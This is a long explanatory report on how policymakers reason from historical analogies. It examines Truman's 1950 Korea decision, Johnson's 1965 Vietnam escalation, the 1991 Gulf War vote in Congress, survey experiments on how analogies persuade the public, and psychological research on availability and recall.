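# How Policymakers Misuse Historical Analogies, and What Can Be Done About It

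## What a historical analogy is and what counts as misusing one

A historical analogy is reasoning from a past event to a present one. An official facing an unfamiliar crisis recalls an older one that looks similar, and either expects the new crisis to unfold the same way or draws a rule from the old one about what to do. Historians, political scientists and psychologists study these analogies because governments have gone to war partly because of them, and many of these scholars think officials use them badly. The American decision in June 1950 to defend South Korea is a standard case.

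### Korea, June 1950

When Japan's rule over Korea ended in 1945, Soviet troops occupied the country north of the 38th parallel and American troops the south. Within two years American planners wanted to withdraw their troops. In September 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, advised that the United States had "little strategic interest" in keeping troops and bases there. In a memorandum reproduced by the Truman Library (1952), they argued that the two divisions in Korea, some 45,000 men, would be a liability in a wider Far Eastern war, and that an American offensive on the Asian mainland would probably go around the peninsula. If an enemy built bases there, they added, air attack could neutralize them with fewer resources than a land campaign. The National Security Council reviewed the question in 1948 and 1949, and the last American combat units left in June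 1949. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a "defensive perimeter" running through Japan, the Ryukyu islands and the Philippines. *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined* (Matray, 2002) points out that this line denied South Korea a guarantee of American military protection.

North Korea invaded on June 25, and within a week American policy had reversed. Flying back to Washington from Missouri, President Harry Truman thought about the 1930s, when Japan took Manchuria, Italy took Ethiopia and Germany took Czechoslovakia while the other powers gave way. Communism, he later wrote in a passage quoted by the New Statesman, was acting "just as Hitler, Mussolini and the Japanese had acted." That evening he met his advisers at Blair House. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1950), General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said they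 must draw the line somewhere, and Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter stressed the analogy to the years between the world wars. In the minutes, nobody questions that comparison or brings up the appraisal of 1947, though Bradley, Army Secretary Frank Pace and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson were all wary of sending ground troops. Truman first sent supplies, then on June 26 freed the Navy and Air Force to attack south of the parallel. He committed ground troops on June 30, after General Douglas MacArthur reported that the South Korean army could not hold.

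On July 19, Truman (1950) explained his reasons to the public in *Radio and Television Address to the American People*. He said the free nations had learned "the fateful lesson of the 1930's", that aggression must be met firmly because appeasement leads to more aggression and eventually war.

China entered the Korean War late in 1950. South Korea survived, and the armistice of 1953 left the border close to where it had been. More than 36,000 Americans died, along with many times that number of Koreans and Chinese. Record (1998), in *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy*, a study for the Air War College, adds that the war also led to permanent American rearmament and to defense guarantees in Asia that made the later intervention in Vietnam easier.

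### The argument written out

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong gave the definition that Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, adopt: a historical analogy is an inference that events separated in time, which agree in one respect, may agree in another as well. The past event is the source case and the present situation is the target case. When someone uses the analogy to predict, the argument has this form:

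1. Past situation X led to outcome Y.
2. The present situation resembles X.
3. So the present situation will lead to something like Y.

In Truman's version, X is a set of unresisted conquests in the 1930s and Y is the Second World War. The present situation is an attack on South Korea that the United States might also leave unresisted, and the conclusion is that doing so would lead to a third world war.

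The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true, because any two events are alike in some way. Stalin and Hitler both ran one-party states, but the argument needed a more specific similarity, that Stalin, like Hitler, would treat one unopposed conquest as permission to attempt another. Similarity in features that did not affect the outcome is surface resemblance. Only causal resemblance, which is similarity in the relations that produced the outcome, gives the conclusion any support.

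The conclusion also does not justify the policy by itself. The three lines predict what will happen if nobody resists. To justify resisting, Truman had to assume that resistance would have stopped the aggressors of the 1930s. Nobody had tried it in time, so this was a judgment about what would have happened. It may well be sound. Record thinks that the Czech army, with British and French help, could probably have beaten off a German invasion in 1938. But it is a separate claim, and it is easy to miss when the whole argument is reduced to a single word such as "Munich," after the 1938 conference at which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

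### Four steps

Psychologists divide analogical reasoning into stages. *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992) describes four. The reasoner retrieves a source case that may be useful, maps its elements onto those of the target, infers something new about the target from the mapping, and then checks the inference against what is known about the target, adapting it if necessary.

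Retrieval in 1950 was quick. Truman had his source case before he landed.

The mapping was harder than it looked. South Korea stood for Ethiopia or Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union for Germany, but North Korea, which did the invading, had no clear counterpart in the 1930s. Ellis (2026), in *The United States and the Causes of War*, notes that the governments of North and South Korea had already clashed many times along the parallel in support of their rival claims to the whole peninsula. Someone who started from that fact might have compared the invasion to a civil war, and the lesson of Munich would have seemed much less relevant. Soviet documents that nobody in Washington could read at the time partly support both mappings. The North Korean leader Kim Il Sung pressed for the invasion through 1949 and Stalin refused him. In the spring of 1950 Stalin agreed, on condition that China's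 leader, Mao Zedong, agreed too.

Inference means concluding that something known only about the source is also true of the target. The aggressors of the 1930s had attacked one country after another, so Truman's advisers expected another attack. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1950) for June 26 reports that the diplomat George Kennan expected it in Formosa (Taiwan), while MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo expected it in Iran.

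People can reason by analogy without evaluating the result. Ghilani and colleagues list only the first three steps in their description of analogical reasoning, and someone who stops there already has a story that seems complete and persuasive. An official has to choose to go further and ask whether the people in the target case want what their counterparts wanted, and whether the inference still holds given the answer.

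### What an analogy does for a decision-maker

In *Analogies at War*, his 1992 book on the American decision in 1965 to fight in Vietnam, Khong argues that analogies influence policymakers' decisions in six ways. Policymakers use them to define a situation, assess the stakes and identify a possible remedy. They also use them to predict whether an option will succeed, judge whether it is morally right and recognize its dangers. Truman's statements in the summer of 1950 include all six uses.

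| Task | What Truman's comparisons supplied |
|---|---|
| Define the situation | An attack by one half of a divided country on the other is an invasion by "the international Communist movement" |
| Weigh the stakes | "our own national security and the peace of the world" |
| Suggest a remedy | Meet aggression firmly |
| Predict success | If the United States is tough now, the Communists will not take "any next steps" |
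| Judge the morality | The attack is "raw aggression, without a shadow of justification" |
| Warn of dangers | Giving way leads to further aggression and then to war |

Five of these entries come from Truman's July address, given three weeks after the decision, so they are better evidence of how he defended it than of how he reached it. The prediction of success comes from a remark to an aide during the crisis and rests on a different source case. According to the New Statesman, Truman said "Korea is the Greece of the Far East," thinking of the firm line he had taken in 1947 with aid to Greece and Turkey. He could hardly have drawn that prediction from the 1930s, which offered a failure to resist but no example of resistance working.

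The second row matters most for what came after. The Joint Chiefs had put a low value on the Korean peninsula, and its geography did not change in June 1950. At Blair House on June 26, Acheson said it was important to do something even if the effort failed, and Johnson said the action would save the situation even if they lost Korea. Neither remark makes sense if the stake was Korea itself. The two men were defending a precedent, which they thought was worth a war because of the comparison with the 1930s.

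### May's charge

The Harvard historian Ernest May published the best-known criticism of reasoning by historical analogy, *"Lessons" of the Past*, in 1973. Gavin (2021), in *What If We Are Wrong?*, quotes its central claim that officials often let their ideas about the lessons of the past guide foreign policy, yet "ordinarily use history badly." May's main examples included American planning for the peace after 1945, the war in Vietnam, and Korea, where he wrote that Truman and his advisers "discarded previous calculations because of a presumed historical maxim."

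The charge of misuse combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that officials take the first analogy that comes to mind and do not look for others. *The Uses of History in the Korean War and Vietnam War* (2014), a reader's summary of May's book, reports his view that the men involved in the Korea decision drew on their own easily available memories, above all from their years in national office. Checking this claim means looking for other cases they considered and set aside. The second claim, made in Farnam Street's *Lessons of the Past* (2010), is that policymakers seize on a likeness without considering the differences. Checking it means finding out whether anyone listed differences or knew of any. The third is that officials reject evidence that goes against the analogy. That is a stronger accusation than never having looked for such evidence, and the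 Blair House minutes support only the weaker one.

The word "ordinarily" makes May's charge a claim about frequency, which a handful of famous cases cannot establish, particularly if an author chose them because they went wrong. May's view is common among scholars. A chapter from Brookings (2016) reports that many of them find policymakers "selective, uncritical, one-dimensional, and biased" in their thinking about the past. Their agreement is some evidence for the charge, but it does not show how often policymakers misuse history.

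Government records give grounds for objecting to May's verdict on Korea. In 1947 the Joint Chiefs considered only whether occupying South Korea served American military security, not what the United States should do if an army crossed the parallel. American officials at the time assumed that Moscow would rely on subversion and avoid open invasion. The attack proved them wrong, so Truman had good reason to set the old assessment aside. May's complaint still holds in part, because nobody made a new assessment. Over five days the president and his advisers argued carefully about ships, aircraft and divisions but hardly discussed whether the situation resembled the 1930s.

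### Bad reasoning and bad outcomes

In this report, misusing an analogy means reasoning badly with it. Someone does this by choosing a source case without looking for others, matching the two cases on features that did not matter, drawing a lesson the source case does not support, or acting on the inference without checking it. The standard is what the person knew or could have found out at the time of the decision, not how the decision turned out.

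The two American decisions on Korea show why the questions have to be kept separate. The withdrawal of 1949 was based on formal advice from the Joint Chiefs and two reviews by the National Security Council. A year later North Korea invaded. Dean Rusk, who attended the Blair House meetings as an assistant secretary of state, came to think that American signals had helped bring on the attack. Rusk (1985), in *Dean Rusk interviewed by Thomas Schoenbaum and Tom Ganschow*, remembered the Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky complaining that the Americans had done everything to show they had no interest in Korea and had then sent troops. Soviet documents complicate this account, since Stalin still feared American intervention when he gave his consent. Even so, a careful decision was followed by a bad outcome. Truman made this point himself in 1952, when his Republican opponents were blaming civilian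 officials for the withdrawal. He released the 1947 memorandum in reply, saying that he meant no criticism of the Joint Chiefs and that the papers would show their views had been justified.

If May is right, the American intervention in Korea in 1950 rested on a maxim nobody examined, yet South Korea kept its independence. Whether the outcome was good is disputed. American Heritage's *Miscalculations and blunders by world leaders precipitated the Korean War* treats the war as a cautionary tale about false assumptions and the toll of military action. Judgments also depend on when people make them. Gavin observes that May, writing in the shadow of Vietnam, thought the American mistake was to fight at all, while a 2021 article by Dan Reiter and Paul Poast locates the mistake earlier, in cutting the American force in Korea to a token presence that could not deter an attack.

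Judging reasoning by its outcome is an easy mistake. In *How to Learn Lessons from History*, Garfinkle (2001) asks whether Americans reasoned wrongly when they treated Soviet communism as being as unappeasable as fascism. He answers that many thought so after Vietnam, but that the end of the Cold War makes this less clear. How the Cold War ended is evidence about whether the belief was true, but not about whether the officials of 1950 had checked it.

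South Korea's survival does not confirm the analogy either. Truman inferred that an unresisted attack would lead to others. The United States resisted, and no invasion of Formosa or Iran followed. One would expect that outcome whether the comparison with the 1930s was right and American firmness stopped a Soviet campaign, or Stalin had planned no such campaign and had merely let Kim Il Sung invade the South.

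## Whether analogies shape decisions or only defend them

May assumes that the comparison with the 1930s helped move Truman to fight in Korea. Sceptics doubt that analogies move leaders much. They think a leader settles on a policy for other reasons, such as strategy, party loyalty or fear of looking weak, and then finds a precedent to suit it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means choosing arguments because they support a conclusion one already prefers. If officials mostly work this way, their analogies may still be bad, but they did not cause the policies. Cognitive bias, meaning the systematic errors people make in memory and judgment, would then explain little about why governments fight, and teaching officials to check their comparisons would mainly improve how they defend their decisions.

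President Lyndon Johnson's decision in July 1965 to fight a ground war in Vietnam is a good test of the sceptical view, because memoranda, meeting notes and taped telephone calls survive from the months before it. Historians can use them to compare what officials told each other with what they told the public.

### The options in July 1965

By early 1965 the South Vietnamese government, supported by the United States, was losing to the Viet Cong, Communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. In January, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, McGeorge Bundy (1965), the national security adviser, warned President Johnson that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara could no longer silently carry out the existing policy and let the president think they saw real hope in it. Johnson began bombing North Vietnam within weeks. By June, according to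 *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, officials accepted that bombing alone would not make North Vietnam negotiate. The Saigon government had just fallen, and they expected a Viet Cong offensive that would cut the country in two. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, had asked for 44 battalions, 34 of them American.

On July 2 Johnson had four rival papers in front of him, from McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Under Secretary of State George Ball and Assistant Secretary William Bundy, McGeorge's brother. Ball wanted to disengage, and William Bundy proposed a "middle way." Johnson told McNamara in a call that morning that the papers depressed him, according to the Presidential Recordings Program's annotated transcript, *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*. He asked whether the United States could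 win even with all its bombers, or whether a few Viet Cong could "continue this thing indefinitely." The annotations also quote McGeorge Bundy's advice to Johnson the night before, to "listen hard" to Ball "and then reject his proposal."

McNamara (1965), in *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, reduced the choice to three courses: withdraw on the best terms available, hold on with about 75,000 troops while the American position probably weakened, or expand substantially. He recommended the third, which Vassar's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara’s Memo to President Johnson* puts at about 175,000 men in 1965, perhaps 100,000 more early in 1966, and possibly others after that. He also wanted to call up 235,000 reservists.

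In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, an extract from his memoirs, Johnson gives his own list of five options. He could try to bring the enemy "to his knees" with the Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force. He could withdraw. He could stay as he was, losing ground and taking casualties. He could ask Congress for large sums of money, call up the reserves, declare a state of emergency and go on a war footing. Or he could give the commanders the men and supplies they said they needed, without those measures. He chose the last and asked each person at the table, and everyone said yes or nodded.

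### What the analogies recommended

Officials applied three past cases to this choice. They took Munich as a reason to resist. At a White House meeting on July 21, Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador-designate to Saigon, said that staying out would bring a greater risk of a third world war. He saw a "similarity to our indolence at Munich," according to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, which record no reply to him.

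The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu suggested the opposite course. In 1954 Vietnamese Communist forces surrounded and captured a French garrison there, and France gave up its war. Ball thought the United States was heading for the same end and used the French experience to argue for getting out. McGeorge Bundy sent Johnson a rebuttal on June 30. Its title, as reproduced in Digital History's *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965), ends with the question "A Useful Analogy?" Bundy argued that France had spent seven years trying to restore colonial rule against a revolution for national independence, which the United States was not doing.

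The analogy with Korea supported sending troops, but with a limit. American soldiers had saved South Korea in 1950. When they advanced north toward the Chinese border, China entered the war and pushed them back.

| Option | Munich | Korea | Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Against | Against | For |
| Hold at about 75,000 troops | Against, if it means slow defeat | Against, since more troops could save the South | Against |
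| Send what the commanders ask for, quietly | For | For | Against |
| Send it, call up the reserves and go on a war footing | For | Doubtful, since it might alarm China | Against |
| All-out bombing of the North | Allows it | Against, since it might bring China in | Against |

### Khong's argument from Korea

In *Analogies at War*, Khong asked why Johnson picked one particular option from the list. The usual explanation was containment, the policy of stopping Communism from spreading. Containment rules out leaving, but a president who believed in it could have chosen almost anything else on the list. The Munich analogy also gives a reason to resist but no guidance about how hard. Khong argued that the Korea analogy gives both. It made the war look like an invasion of the South by the North, with high stakes and a good chance that American intervention would succeed, and it implied that frightening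 China would be dangerous. An official with Korea in mind would send enough men to hold the South and avoid any step that looked like the start of a march on Hanoi, the North's capital, which is roughly what Johnson did.

Public speeches could not prove that analogies shape decisions because, as sceptics argue, leaders may cite analogies in public only to defend choices they have already made. Khong therefore relied on declassified minutes and memoranda and on interviews with former officials, and he found that Korea was the precedent officials used most often in private.

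Tapes that he could not have heard partly support him. The Los Angeles Times' *LBJ Viewed Vietnam in ’64 as ‘Damn Mess,’ Tapes Show* reported their release in 1997, five years after his book. In the Presidential Recordings Program's *Lyndon Johnson and McGeorge Bundy on 2 March 1964*, Bundy is about to have lunch with Joseph Alsop, a columnist who wanted a bigger American effort in Vietnam, and Johnson suggests asking Alsop whether he wants to "start another Korea." In the program's *Lyndon Johnson and McGeorge Bundy on 27 May 1964*, Johnson says he lay awake the night before thinking about Vietnam and that "it looks like to me we're getting into another Korea." He also says he believes the Chinese Communists are coming into it.

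Johnson made these remarks to his own adviser more than a year before the decision, with no public to win over. They show that he connected Vietnam with Korea and Korea with China. They are weaker evidence for Khong's other point, because Johnson spoke of Korea as something to dread and didn't say it had turned out well. If the comparison alone had governed his choice, he might have stayed out. According to American RadioWorks, Robert Dallek, a biographer of Johnson, thinks the doubts Johnson expressed to Senator Richard Russell on the same day in May deserve some skepticism.

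A bigger difficulty is that Korea did not clearly favor the quiet option over mobilization. Truman called up reservists in 1950 and declared a national emergency that December, so an official who followed the Korean precedent closely would have done the same. Some of Johnson's advisers cited other precedents for mobilization. In *Lyndon Johnson and Mike Mansfield on 27 July 1965*, from the Presidential Recordings Program, Johnson tells Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, that many in his cabinet wanted him to call up the reserves because President John F. Kennedy had done so in the 1961 Berlin crisis and again in the Cuban missile crisis. Russell had given him the same advice a day earlier, saying the Communists "understood it in Berlin," but Johnson turned it down.

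Johnson explains his reasons most fully in the Presidential Recordings Program's *Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 26 July 1965*. He says a call-up is "too dramatic," would commit him "where I can't get out," and would make the North Vietnamese press Moscow for commitments it was not yet giving. He told Mansfield that he did not want to push into Hanoi and force Russia or China to do more. This fear matches the lesson of 1950, but Johnson does not mention 1950 in these calls, and he had fresh grounds for worry. He thought Soviet crews were manning the missiles that had just shot down an American plane, and Ball had told the July 21 meeting that China was ordering blood plasma from Japan. That week's news could have led him to the same conclusion even if he had no memory of Korea.

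Russell mentioned Korea in that call to argue that Vietnam was different. The Koreans, he said, "fought every inch of the way" and enlarged their army every month despite staggering losses, while the South Vietnamese were letting theirs run down. Johnson did not pursue the point and changed the subject to how he should announce his decision.

### Duffy's objection

The political scientist Gavan Duffy objected that the structure of American domestic politics explains Johnson's choice and that Khong had credited analogies with an influence they did not have. On this account, Johnson's political position at home ruled out both withdrawal and mobilization. If he withdrew, his opponents would blame him for losing a country to Communism. If he mobilized, he would need Congress, which might then turn against his domestic program. In late July Congress was about to pass the Voting Rights Act and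 Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans.

The records give Duffy's argument a good deal of support. On July 2 Johnson told McNamara that when he had asked Congress for authority in 1964, "we had no intention of committing this many ground troops." He expected a long debate whether or not he asked for more authority. McNamara thought a request to call up reserves could rally Congress behind the war. Johnson said that made sense but did not make the request. At the end of the July 21 meeting, according to the State Department notes, he asked how the rest of the government could compete with McNamara for press coverage. He wanted the public reminded that his administration was also working on the economy and health.

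Reputation mattered as well. In a March 1965 memorandum included in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, assigned percentages to American aims in Vietnam, giving 70 percent to avoiding a humiliating defeat. Someone could have that priority without thinking about any particular past event.

Khong argues that rival explanations account for American involvement in Vietnam in general but not for the option Johnson chose. This objection works against containment. It works less well against Duffy's explanation, because domestic politics also rules out both withdrawal and mobilization, leaving Johnson with the quiet middle course. Khong's and Duffy's explanations predict the same decision, so the decision is not evidence for one over the other.

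A better answer to Duffy is that Johnson's idea of his domestic position was itself partly an analogy. He wrote in his memoirs that abandoning Vietnam would start a "divisive and destructive debate," as had happened when the Communists took power in China, and he expected the quarrel over "who lost Vietnam" to be worse. Republicans had attacked Truman after 1949 for letting China fall, and Johnson used that case to predict what would happen to him if he withdrew.

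The Dominican Republic, where Johnson sent troops in April 1965, is a similar case. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *McGeorge Bundy* (2025), the transcript of a 1993 interview, Dallek asks about Johnson's talk of preventing another Cuba. Bundy replies that it was not "just drama in his voice" and that Johnson really did not want to be "the guy who lost another island." A sceptic could call this motive domestic politics, and a psychologist could call the same motive reasoning from a vivid precedent.

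The evidence strongly supports Khong's claim that the Korean War was on Johnson's mind and made him fear China, but only weakly supports his claim that Korea, rather than Congress, led Johnson not to call up the reserves.

### Congress and the Gulf War

Scholars can study records of Johnson's private conversations, but for a legislature they mostly have speeches and votes. The best-known test using such evidence favors the sceptics. After Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, Congress debated whether to authorize a war to drive it out. Supporters compared the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein to Hitler and warned of another Munich. Opponents warned of another Vietnam. In January 1991 Congress voted for war, 250 to 183 in the House and 52 to 47 in the Senate. All but two Republican senators voted yes, and only ten Democrats joined them.

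Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, concluded that members of Congress used the two analogies mostly as "post-hoc justifications" for choices that ideology and party had already determined. A senator's party predicted the vote fairly well, and knowing which war the senator had talked about improved the prediction little.

This is good evidence that the floor debate changed few votes, but analogies may have shaped members' views earlier. A Democrat who had opposed the Vietnam War for twenty years might belong to the party's liberal wing partly because of Vietnam, and a test that first accounts for ideology would then miss the analogy's influence. The finding also covers only several hundred legislators voting on a president's proposal under party pressure. Extending it to Truman in June 1950 or Johnson in July 1965 is risky, because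 presidents and their advisers have to devise the proposal, often in a few days and with no party line to follow.

### How well analogies persuade the public

Sceptics also have to explain why leaders use analogies that don't shape their thinking. Presumably leaders use them to win support, and experiments can test whether that works.

*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz 2024) reports three survey experiments on 4,444 American adults, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants read about an invented crisis in 2030 and a president's response to it. Some read only about the decision, while others also read a historical analogy justifying it. Everyone then rated whether the president had chosen the best strategy.

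The first experiment used two hypothetical scenarios. In one, China invades Taiwan and the president responds forcefully, citing Munich. In the other, China builds a base in Panama and the president imposes a blockade, citing the Cuban missile crisis. In the second experiment, the president either intervenes to protect the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, comparing the intervention to Bosnia, or orders a limited strike on Iranian nuclear sites, citing Vietnam or the Philippine–American War as a reason not to attempt regime change.

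On average, the analogy raised the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, and for hawks and doves. The Vietnam and Philippine comparisons had no statistically significant effect. Blair and colleagues suggest that this is because those comparisons were arguments against overthrowing the Iranian government but did not directly support the strike the president had ordered.

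The third experiment tested what the analogy itself added, again using an invasion of Taiwan. In three versions of his justification, the president argued that China had expansionist goals and that taking Taiwan would encourage it to take more. He based this on Munich, his gut, or experts at the Defense and State Departments. Citing Munich persuaded people more than citing his gut, but Blair and colleagues could not distinguish its effect from that of citing experts. The comparison with people who read no justification therefore overstates what history contributes, since much of the 7.4 points seems to come from having a reasoned justification of any kind. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), adds that the other justifications work through similar mechanisms.

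Analogies had the largest effect on opinions of the president, raising favorable ratings of his competence, intelligence and knowledge of history by 14.2 points, compared with 7.8 points for the belief that the policy would succeed. A president therefore gains from citing Munich whether or not it influenced him, which is a good reason not to read his speech as a record of how he decided. But the result also raises a problem for the sceptics. If expert advice wins just as much support for a policy, a leader who cares only about winning support has no special reason to choose history. Blair and colleagues suggest that analogies may help leaders themselves decide, or that leaders may overrate them as rhetoric.

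Analogies in speeches from an actual war had less effect. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky addressed foreign parliaments with references to each country's own past. According to The Conversation's *Your past is my present*, he told the German parliament that Germans were standing behind a wall "between freedom and slavery." Menon, Abramson and colleagues (2025), in *Your Past is my Present*, showed excerpts to people in four countries. The British excerpts drew on the Second World War, the American ones on Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the German and Israeli ones on the Holocaust. The excerpts stirred distinct emotions in every country but raised support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel, where people thought their country was doing too little.

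The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Blair and colleagues asked Americans to judge a president's choice in a crisis they had never thought about, while Menon and colleagues tried to change opinions about a war people had been watching on the news. Analogies probably work best before people have made up their minds, and even then an explicit comparison may not be the best method. In experiments on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, Shulman (2025) found that drawing the parallel at the outset did not work, but describing a past conflict and its peace process without mentioning the current one was more successful. Motivated reasoning also affects audiences. The effects in Shulman's experiments were often stronger among people on the left and in the center than on the right. Blair and colleagues cite similar work from Chile, where comparing police brutality to repression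 under the dictator Augusto Pinochet increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to favor it.

### Telling a guide from a decoration

Since leaders gain from citing history in public, the most useful evidence is an analogy that someone used in private before the decision, as Johnson did in his call to Bundy in May 1964. Truman's account of his flight to Washington is weaker evidence than it looks, because he wrote it years later, when he had a war to justify. Finletter's remark at Blair House is better evidence, since the minutes date from that night. But private remarks can also be meant to persuade. When Lodge brought up Munich on July 21, he was trying to persuade the president and was already on record as supporting McNamara's troop request.

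Another useful test is whether the analogy favored one option over others that the person's party, office or earlier views would equally have allowed. Munich fails this test for Johnson's 1965 decisions on Vietnam because it fits nearly every option except withdrawal. Korea does better, but Johnson's worries about Congress could also explain the choice he made.

A third sign is how someone treats an analogy that counts against his policy. McGeorge Bundy criticized the comparison with France in a memorandum on June 30, and the next day advised Johnson to hear Ball out and reject his proposal. On July 21 Johnson asked Ball whether pulling out of Korea would be like pulling out of Vietnam, and Bundy answered that it was "not analogous," because Korea had a settled status quo. Both objections may be right, but Bundy evidently knew how to test a comparison, and someone who tests only the comparisons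 that threaten his policy is probably defending a conclusion he has already reached.

The strongest sign that an analogy shaped a decision is that it made a policymaker give up a policy he wanted or accept one he disliked. The Korean War analogy may have done this to Johnson in 1964, when it gave him a reason to dread the war in Vietnam that his advisers were preparing for. By July 1965 it no longer stopped him, and at most it affected how he fought.

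## Recall: which past events come to mind first

When Lyndon Johnson lay awake worrying about Vietnam in May 1964, he thought of Korea. He could have thought of Malaya, where Britain had spent twelve years defeating a Communist insurgency, or of the Philippines, where the government had beaten the Huk guerrillas with American advice but no American combat troops. Both, like Vietnam, were guerrilla wars in Southeast Asia, and some of his officials did cite Malaya. But Korea was an American war, it had ended only eleven years earlier, and Johnson had sat in the Senate throughout it. Recall limits the rest of an official's reasoning, because he can compare the present only with cases that occur to him.

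### Availability

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But it is much easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K in third place, and 105 people chose the first position for most of the letters. In another experiment, people listened to a recorded list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When 99 listeners judged which sex had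 more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Other listeners, asked to write down the names they remembered, recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

Counting words can show that an answer about letters is wrong, but a judgment about a crisis that has happened only once can't be checked that way. Tversky and Kahneman offered a conjecture about such judgments, using the example of a clinician judging whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. Sometimes the clinician thinks of a single memorable patient and relies mainly on how closely the new patient resembles that one. Suicides are also easier to remember than depressed patients who never attempted it, so the remembered cases exaggerate the danger.

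As a source case, Munich has the same defect. Many people remember the seizures of territory that led to the Second World War, but few remember Lithuania's 1923 seizure of Memel, a formerly German port under Allied administration. The Allies accepted it, and Lithuania did not go on to attack anyone else.

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) pointed out in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* that the 1973 experiments left their own explanation in doubt. The listeners may have judged by how easily the famous names came to mind, or they may just have remembered more famous names and judged from those. The psychologist Shelley Taylor had already remarked that the second explanation would make availability a rather trivial idea, since people always judge by what comes to mind.

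To test whether ease of recall itself matters, Schwarz and colleagues asked forty students to describe either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, or the same number when they had behaved unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Most people could easily think of eight or nine examples but found it very hard to think of more than ten. The table gives the average ratings on a ten-point scale.

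| Examples requested | Students recalling assertive behavior | Students recalling unassertive behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Twelve | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Students who had come up with twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than students who had come up with six. The first group had twice as much evidence but had struggled to find it, and they apparently took the difficulty to mean that they were not very assertive. The result fell just short of statistical significance in this small sample, but it held up in a second experiment with 158 participants. In a third, the effect disappeared when participants had a reason to blame the difficulty on something other than their own memory.

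In foreign policy, this suggests that an analogy can seem more convincing because it came to mind quickly. Truman had thought of three examples from the 1930s before his plane landed. If he had needed ten, the effort might have made him less sure that unopposed conquest always leads to more conquest. By the same reasoning, an adviser asked for a dozen objections to an analogy could end up trusting it more if he gives up after five. Both examples are extrapolations from research in which students rated their own personalities. An official also has to think of a case that seems relevant, which depends partly on its likeness to the present. Laboratory work suggests that surface resemblance strongly affects which cases come to mind.

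### The last great crisis

Ernest May's evidence about recall comes from American policy between the 1930s and the 1960s. According to Farnam Street, he found that policymakers tend to be a generation behind, following policies that would have suited the previous crisis.

In the 1930s, the crisis that came to mind first was the First World War. Between 1935 and 1937 Congress banned arms sales and loans to countries at war and barred Americans from traveling on their ships, because many people thought these ties had dragged the country into the war in 1917. Such laws might have kept the United States out of that war, but they did nothing to prevent the Second World War.

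Planners in the 1940s tried to avoid the mistakes of the 1919 peace. Woodrow Wilson had agreed to an armistice before Allied armies entered Germany, and German nationalists later claimed that their army had never lost, so Franklin Roosevelt demanded unconditional surrender. Wilson had taken no leading Republican to the peace conference, and the Senate rejected his treaty, so Roosevelt put senior Republicans on the delegation that negotiated the United Nations Charter. May criticizes the planners for concentrating on stopping Germany and Japan from starting another war and giving too little thought to a quarrel with the Soviet Union, which became the main problem almost at once. Officials then saw Soviet conduct as a repeat of German conduct in the 1930s.

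People who manage land near rivers seem to reason in a similar way. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study by Robert Kates, who found that managers on flood plains saw no need to worry about floods worse than those they had recently experienced.

The idea that officials recall the last great crisis fits May's cases better than his "one generation" does. The neutrality laws came about twenty years after the First World War, but Munich was only nine years in the past in 1947. The pattern also doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. The settlement of 1919 had failed, and its faults were worth correcting whether or not trouble with Moscow was coming. If May is right, the planners' mistake was to correct those faults without also planning for trouble with Moscow.

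### What makes an event stick

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that an event is likely to influence a person's later judgments if they experienced it first-hand, if it came early in their adult life or career, if it had serious consequences for them or their country, and if they know few other cases that might suggest a different view.

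The 1915 Gallipoli landings, in which British-led forces failed to capture the Turkish peninsula from the sea, illustrate the effect of first-hand experience. In its *Book Review* of Jervis's book, the Australian Army site The Cove reports his comparison of the British and American responses. The British decided that amphibious attacks were unlikely to work, while the Americans, who had not been there, saw that new equipment and methods might solve the problem and developed the tactics they later used against Japan.

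A career, like a battle, can affect what comes to mind first. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) describes Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador in London before the Second World War. Kennedy had chaired the agencies that regulated the stock market and merchant shipping, and he attributed German aggression to a weak economy. The paper also cites an experiment in which executives from sales, accounting and production read the same business case. Although they were told to consider the company as a whole, their analyses still reflected their own departments.

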